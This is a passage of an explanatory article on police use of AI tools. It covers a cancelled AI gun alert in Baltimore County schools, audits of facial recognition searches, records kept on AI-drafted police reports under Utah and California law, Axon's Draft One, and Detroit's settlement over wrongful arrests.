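The principal nevertheless reported it 11 minutes after the cancellation. According to The Banner's account of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the later text cancelling the alert. During the investigation, the principal said they had tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

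The pupils' lawyer gives a different account in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, saying that the principal "overrides the cancellation". The court has not decided which account is right. In both, the principal had only the picture that the reviewers had already seen. A force can guard against both possibilities by requiring anyone who wants to revive a cancelled alert to speak to the person who cancelled it.

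All 15 people who first received the alert, ten of them from the police, also received the cancellation, according to Omnilert. But the officers who went to the school had not seen the cancellation, according to the lawsuit. They heard about the alert later, through two phone calls and a forwarded picture, and nobody passed the cancellation on to them. A police sergeant had helped to cancel the alert, so the department already had the information it needed to keep its officers away.

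A forwarded screenshot makes this worse because it doesn't change when the alert is cancelled. A link to the current record would at least show that reviewers had withdrawn the alert. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's related finding that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police become involved.

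The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law is one of the organisations representing the pupils in the lawsuit. Its page about the case, *Omnilert*, proposes that the dispatch system record cancellations automatically, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone and tell officers when a call came from an AI alert. In Baltimore County, the call reached the first officer as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds as if a witness had seen a gun.

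Of these proposals, the dispatcher's check would probably have helped the most, because it would have worked whether or not a frightened principal noticed a text message, and no matter who forwarded the picture. The inspector general makes more modest recommendations, which are to review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of its text messages, and train school and police staff twice a year. More training may help, but investigators could not confirm the earlier training because nobody gave them attendance records.

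Omnilert said in its statement about the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", which goes slightly too far. If a teacher sees a pupil take out a gun after reviewers have cancelled an alert, the teacher should call the police immediately, and the dispatcher should record the call as a new report from a witness.

The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects, not race or gender. But software that doesn't consider race can still make more mistakes with some groups, for example if its cameras capture dark skin less clearly. The schools would need to compare false alerts across groups of pupils to check for this.

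British police could make the same mistake with live facial recognition. In the Metropolitan Police's early trials, the control room sometimes radioed a description before deciding whether the match was credible. If a control room does this and then rejects the match, it should announce the rejection on the same channel and wait for each officer who heard the description to acknowledge the rejection.

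### Too many reports, and too few

People who are told about every alert may stop reading alerts and cancellations carefully if they receive too many false alarms. Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% needed the police, according to The Banner.

Too many reports from officers would cause the same trouble. If every constable sent the system owner a full report on every rejected face, the owner would have no time to find the reports of dangerous errors. It is better to let officers record routine errors with one click and keep full reports for the warning signs listed earlier. The product manager can then look for patterns in the one-click records. A force that gets hundreds of full reports a month should check whether its officers have misunderstood the rule or the system really is that bad before it blames them for complaining.

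Under-reporting is a greater danger than over-reporting, because a manager can see when too many reports arrive but cannot see the ones officers decided not to send. Reporting a fault takes an officer's time and usually benefits someone else. It may also mean admitting a mistake. For example, an officer who discovers that a chatbot invented a line in a witness summary may already have sent the summary to a colleague, and may know that the police watchdog has warned that well-meaning officers could be dismissed for using AI outside policy.

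Rank makes it harder to escalate a concern. At West Midlands Police, nobody who knew that the false football fixture came from Copilot told the chief constable in time. The detective in Reno spoke up, but testified that she was then ordered not to write it down.

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects police officers and staff from retaliation when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing. But it does not excuse their own breaches of policy, which many of them will worry about. A force could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake reported promptly, while still investigating deliberate misuse. It would have to keep that promise even when the mistake is embarrassing, because officers will judge the policy by what happens to the first colleague who relies on it.

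Officers also need to hear what happened to their reports. If a constable flags a faulty camera and gets no answer, she may reasonably decide not to report the next fault. A two-line reply would be enough, even if only to confirm that the system owner checked the camera and found nothing wrong.

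## Records, audits and consequences

An officer can answer yes to every question in the CENTRIC guidance, be wrong about several and still go ahead, because the answers have no consequences. A check constrains officers only if a "no" or a false "yes" has a consequence. For example, the software could block the search, a supervisor could refuse to approve it, or an auditor with the power to act could find the problem later.

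Forces can use four methods to bring this about:

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access blocked without current training | People who never trained or whose training has lapsed | Trained people who break the rules, and anyone who receives a result without logging in |
| Required fields before a search | Forgotten steps, and searches that belong to no case | False or copied answers |
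| Supervisor approval | Requests that look wrong to someone who knows the rules and the team's cases | Requests that look right, and anything a busy supervisor does not read |
| Later audit | Patterns across many searches, and answers that do not fit the case file | Whatever falls outside the sample; it also comes too late to prevent harm |

Training requirements, request forms and supervisor approval do little against deliberate misuse. Suppose a detective has a photograph of a man his former wife is seeing and wants to know who he is. The detective's training is up to date, so he can use the face-search system. The request form requires a crime number and a reason, so he enters the number of a burglary he is investigating and types "identify suspect". The request looks routine to his sergeant, who approves it.

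An auditor could catch him only by opening the burglary file and finding that the photograph is not in it. If the auditor just checks that every field is complete, the search will pass a fourth time.

A blocked account or a required field can stop an honest mistake before it does any harm, whereas an audit may find it months after the arrest. A force therefore needs both controls that prevent careless searches and an audit that compares the record with evidence the officer did not write.

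Required fields and approvals also become less effective over time. Officers learn which phrase the form accepts and paste it in every time, which a force can detect by counting identical entries. A supervisor who has approved 500 requests and refused none may have received only sound requests, or may have stopped reading them. The force could check this by submitting a test request that cites a closed case.

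### What to write down

Big Brother Watch responded to the inspectorate's report on face searches by warning that people could become suspects without any record of why. The group said police "aren't even logging" their use of the technology. That claim is stronger than Biometric Update's account, which describes the record-keeping as inconsistent. But an inconsistent record is little help to someone like Alvi Choudhury, who needs to know why officers believed a match.

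A usable record has six parts. This invented example is for a face search after a burglary:

| Part | Entry | What a reviewer can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identify the man who took the till from a shop at 2.10 am on 4 November; crime number | The crime report |
| Permission | Force policy allows searches for burglary suspects; sergeant approved at 9.40 am | The policy in force that day |
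| Input | Still from the shop's camera, cropped to one face; software version and threshold | The original recording |
| Output | All five candidates, with their scores | The system's own log |
| Decision | Candidate 2 sent to the investigator as a possible match; the others rejected | What the investigator received |
| Reasons | Scar above the left eyebrow in both pictures; hairline hidden by a cap; no other evidence yet | The pictures and the case file |

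The software can fill in most of the input and output automatically, which saves time and makes the entries harder to falsify. The operator has to write the reasons, and should do so before anyone acts on the match, because reasons written after an arrest tend to justify it. If the operator later notices a mistake, the system should add the correction and keep the original entry.

The investigator then needs to keep a shorter record of what they received, what other evidence they found and what they did. Without it, the file would show that the operator was cautious but not whether anyone heeded that caution. The record would also help forces find out whether their searches solve crimes. Inspectors found that forces often could not show this.

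Police must not keep people's photographs indefinitely. The inspectors found custody images still available for searches after they should have been deleted. Biometric Update reports that the Information Commissioner's Office could not confirm that Metropolitan Police investigators followed the retention rules for the images they submit. Each record should therefore carry a deletion date, based on how long a trial, appeal or complaint might require it.

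### How forces audit their face searches

National rules require police forces to audit 1% of their retrospective face-search records. LBC reports figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, cited by the inspectorate, on how forces in England and Wales had done:

- Two forces had audited the required number.
- Ten had audited more than that.
- Seven had not appointed an auditor.
- Two had auditors who could not get into the Police National Database.
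- 22 had sent no return, or an incomplete one.

The figures cover all 43 local forces in England and Wales. Twelve did at least what the rules require, so it would be unfair to say that only two complied. Some of the 22 may also have done the audit but not completed the paperwork. But seven forces had nobody to do the audit and two had given the job to someone who could not see the records, problems a chief officer could fix in a week.

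The national audit and a checklist for officers share a weakness, because people can leave them incomplete. Twenty-two forces did not send the audit a complete return, so any consequences for failing to do so were not enough to make them comply.

A flat 1% also suits some forces much better than others. Two forces made more than 25,000 search requests each in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000, according to Biometric Update. One percent is more than 250 records for each of the first two, but fewer than ten for each of the others. If a tenth of a force's searches lacked a proper reason, a random sample of 250 would almost certainly include some of them, but a sample of nine would include none about 39% of the time.

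Even 250 records are too few to find rare misuse. If the detective in the example ran five improper searches in a year, a random 1% sample would have a 5% chance of including any of them. Auditors should also pick out suspicious searches, such as those by officers not assigned to the case, or repeated searches for the same face that lead to no further enquiries. Small forces could audit a fixed minimum of, say, 50 records.

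Forces can only audit AI use that they have recorded. The Information Commissioner's Office has recommended that all forces keep comprehensive logs of their facial recognition use and develop internal audit procedures, according to Biometric Update. The national review of audit requirements, due by June 2027, could also cover sample sizes.

### Reading an officer's prompts

Authorised staff at Kent Police can use Microsoft Purview, a separate application, to read the exact prompts officers type into the Copilot chatbot. They may do this only when there is a business need, such as a professional standards investigation into misuse of police computers. Other colleagues cannot see the prompts. Misuse can lead to disciplinary or legal action.

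Prompts can show what an officer asked the system to do when the finished document does not. "Summarise this statement" and "make this statement more convincing" might produce similar paragraphs, but only the first is an honest request. Investigators looking into allegations like those in Derbyshire would want to see the prompts first.

However, Kent describes checking prompts when there is already a reason to, rather than sampling them routinely, so misuse that nobody suspects may never be found. An audit of Copilot also wouldn't show what an officer typed into ChatGPT on their own phone. Routine sampling would catch more misuse, but some officers would probably switch to their own phones if they thought a supervisor might read every clumsy question. The force could limit the sample to a few prompts a month and have someone outside the officer's chain of command read them.

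Users can refer back to their Copilot chats for 60 days, but a trial may take place a year or more after the investigation. If a prompt and its answer are relevant to a case, the detective should save both to the case file straight away.

### Two laws on AI-drafted reports

Two American states require police to keep certain records when they use AI to help write a report. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect in May 2025. California's *Penal Code section 13663*, passed as SB 524, took effect in January 2026.

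| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Official reports that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation | Any police report or other record made partly or wholly with generative AI |
| Disclosure | Names each AI program and states that AI wrote the report fully or in part | States that the record contains AI-generated content |
| Sign-off | Officer signs that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | Author certifies that they read and reviewed it for accuracy |
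| First draft | Kept for as long as the final report | No duty to keep it |
| Audit trail | Who used the AI, and any recordings it drew on | None required |

Utah also requires each agency to have a policy that lists the permitted tools and tasks and warns that a breach may lead to discipline. Its law is broader than California's. An officer who types rough notes into a general chatbot and asks for a report would have to disclose this in Utah, but may fall outside California's definition, which refers to recordings and dictation.

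California requires more than Utah does, because the officers it covers must sign that the facts are true. An officer who reads a draft carefully but misses an error has still done what Utah's certificate describes, but in California would have signed something untrue.

Keeping the AI's first draft makes the biggest difference because it shows whether an error came from the software or the officer. Suppose a driver says "yeah" several times while an officer is talking, only to show that he is listening, and the report states that he admitted drinking. If that sentence is in the draft, the software made the error and the officer didn't correct it; otherwise, the officer added it. In the California Senate press release on SB 524, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association argued that police narratives too often become "the default truth". A defence lawyer who has the draft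 can better question such a narrative.

### Drafts that disappear

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025 and found that it did not save the drafts it generated. Officers copied the text into their reports, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon manager said that nobody expects officers to save every draft they type in a word processor.

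EFF replied that an AI-drafted report has two authors, while a word-processed draft has one. That is right, and the AI draft may be the only evidence of what the software contributed. Axon is also right that keeping drafts makes work, since somebody has to store them, search them and hand them over. But if a draft differs from the final report in a way that helps the defendant, discarding it to save prosecutors trouble keeps that difference from the defence.

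Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list the reports that Draft One had helped to write. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required officers to include a disclosure in each of these reports, so a search for the words "Draft One" found more than 3,000 from about four months. With a standard disclosure, auditors can find the reports and readers can see that the software was used.

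When California passed its law, EFF wrote that departments would have to persuade Axon to change Draft One, save the drafts themselves or stop using it. Axon has apparently changed it, since its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among the audit tools. But the guide also warns that officers who work in the company's Axon Evidence system will lose the draft they are editing if they close the browser tab. A California police chief should test whether the department can retrieve a first draft from last month.

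Even a saved first draft may not show whether a statement came from the officer or the AI. Before Draft One produces any text, the officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include in the narrative. The audit trail shows that the officer added details but not what they were, so a false sentence in the AI's draft could have come from the officer. California requires departments to keep the first draft and details of the recordings, but does not require them to keep the officer's additions or any later drafts.

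Axon's Draft One also has features meant to make officers read the reports they sign. It leaves bracketed gaps where the recording lacks information, and officers can't submit a report until they have dealt with them. A department can also set it to insert obvious errors that the officer must remove, or to require a minimum amount of editing. Finally, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

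An officer in a hurry could meet these requirements by deleting the brackets, removing the silly errors and rewording a few sentences. Officers can also copy 250 characters at a time, up to half the draft, before they have to sign anything. Inserting less obvious errors, such as the wrong colour of car, would better test whether officers read the draft carefully. This would be fairly safe if the software blocked any report that still contained one, but EFF reports that a bug had let officers get round the safeguards at least three times.

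### When a court wants to know more

If an officer tells a court that AI helped with a report, the court may ask how much of it AI wrote, and the officer may not be able to answer. In November 2026, Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a drink-driving suspect because he could not tell how much of the trooper's statement AI had written. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that the trooper had disclosed using Truleo, an AI product. According to the disclosure, the facts came from the officer's own account, but the court did not have it.

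In a second case that month, Fenzel gave limited weight to a report drafted with Draft One, for much the same reason. He still found probable cause, the grounds needed to hold someone, for the minor charges. He rejected the serious charge because the report lacked facts that the offence requires, not because AI helped draft it. The police department in the case knew of no other commissioner in the county who shared his view of AI-drafted reports.

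The county's prosecutors have offered police a sample disclosure, while admitting that they do not know exactly what judges want. In it, the officer states that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" and personally supplied all the facts. That may be true if the officer had a chatbot tidy up their notes, but it would often be false if they used Draft One, which writes the narrative from a recording. An officer who pastes in the sample to satisfy the court could therefore sign an untrue statement about how they wrote the report. Attaching the first draft would be more useful to the court than a better-worded disclaimer.

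### Detroit before and after the settlement

Detroit's police had a sensible written policy on face searches in 2019, but no binding rule until years later. Under the 2019 policy, a match was only a lead and could not justify an arrest on its own. In 2023 they nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match, and held her for 11 hours on suspicion of robbery and carjacking.

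The 2024 settlement over Robert Williams's wrongful arrest made the rule harder to evade by requiring independent evidence, reviewed by a supervisor, before a line-up or a warrant. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, the city also agreed to train officers on the risks of facial recognition, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit every case since 2017 in which police had used a face search to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

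Facial recognition searches by Detroit's police then fell from 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026). All nine searches in 2025 were for Black males, and one produced a lead. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's Board of Police Commissioners, welcomed the decline because she wants the technology to be a last resort. British inspectors, by contrast, have urged forces to search more.

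The settlement probably caused much of the fall, but not all of it. The number had already dropped from 136 in 2021 to 100 in 2023, and Woodruff's lawsuit gave the department another reason for caution.

The drop in searches is also not evidence that detectives make better decisions about matches. Woodruff's arrest was one known wrongful arrest from 100 searches in 2023. If detectives were just as careless in 2025, nine searches would lead to no wrongful arrest about 91% of the time. Fewer searches still protect people, because detectives have fewer false matches to act on. But detectives may also skip searches that would have identified a murderer, and the totals do not measure how often that happens.

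The case files would be better evidence. With only nine searches in a year, an auditor could read every file and see whether detectives had independent evidence before each line-up or warrant, and whether the supervisor ever sent one back. Reading the 2023 files in the same way would show whether anything had changed. An auditor should also look for unsolved cases in which a search was allowed but nobody asked for one.

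### Who takes the blame?

These forms and signatures could mainly serve to make officers answer for other people's decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly end up taking the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

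Axon designs Draft One, the department decides which safeguards to switch on, and the officer signs the report. In its guide, Axon tells users that reviewing the draft is "YOUR responsibility". Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told an audience of chiefs, "The software does not testify. Your officer is the one who testifies." An officer who signs a report containing an invented fact may lose the trust of prosecutors and, as a result, the ability to give evidence.

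Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026) reports that Atstupenas told police chiefs that buying an AI report-writing system was their decision, not their IT department's. Chiefs should also find out whether the system saves time. A randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports found no significant reduction in the time officers spent writing. If a chief assumes it does save time and gives officers less time for paperwork, officers will be signing to confirm a careful review they didn't have time to do.

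Clear rules can protect officers too. Someone in Kent who uses Copilot for a briefing timeline can point to the line in the procedure that permits it. Under California law, an AI draft is not the officer's statement, so a lawyer can attribute the software's words to the officer only if they are in the signed report. A saved draft also helps an officer show where a mistake came from, and makes it harder for one who lied to blame the software.

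In Reno, a form that recorded only Richard Jager's decision to arrest Jason Killinger would have left out the sergeant's instruction and the department's lack of a policy on face matches.

Senior officers therefore need to keep records as well. The College of Policing's *Governance* (2025) tells forces to document all their decisions about an AI system, the alternatives they considered, any trade-offs, and what difference the ethics committee's advice made. After a wrongful arrest, an investigator should read these records alongside the officer's. They may show that the force chose a low threshold to get more leads, or decided not to train the people who receive the results.

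A force can avoid much of the unfairness by asking officers to sign only for what they could have checked. For example, an investigator can reasonably sign "I looked for other evidence and found that he was at work that night", but not "this system is accurate and free from bias", because an investigator cannot know whether that is true. A force that puts the second statement on the form is asking a constable to vouch for the chief officer's decision.
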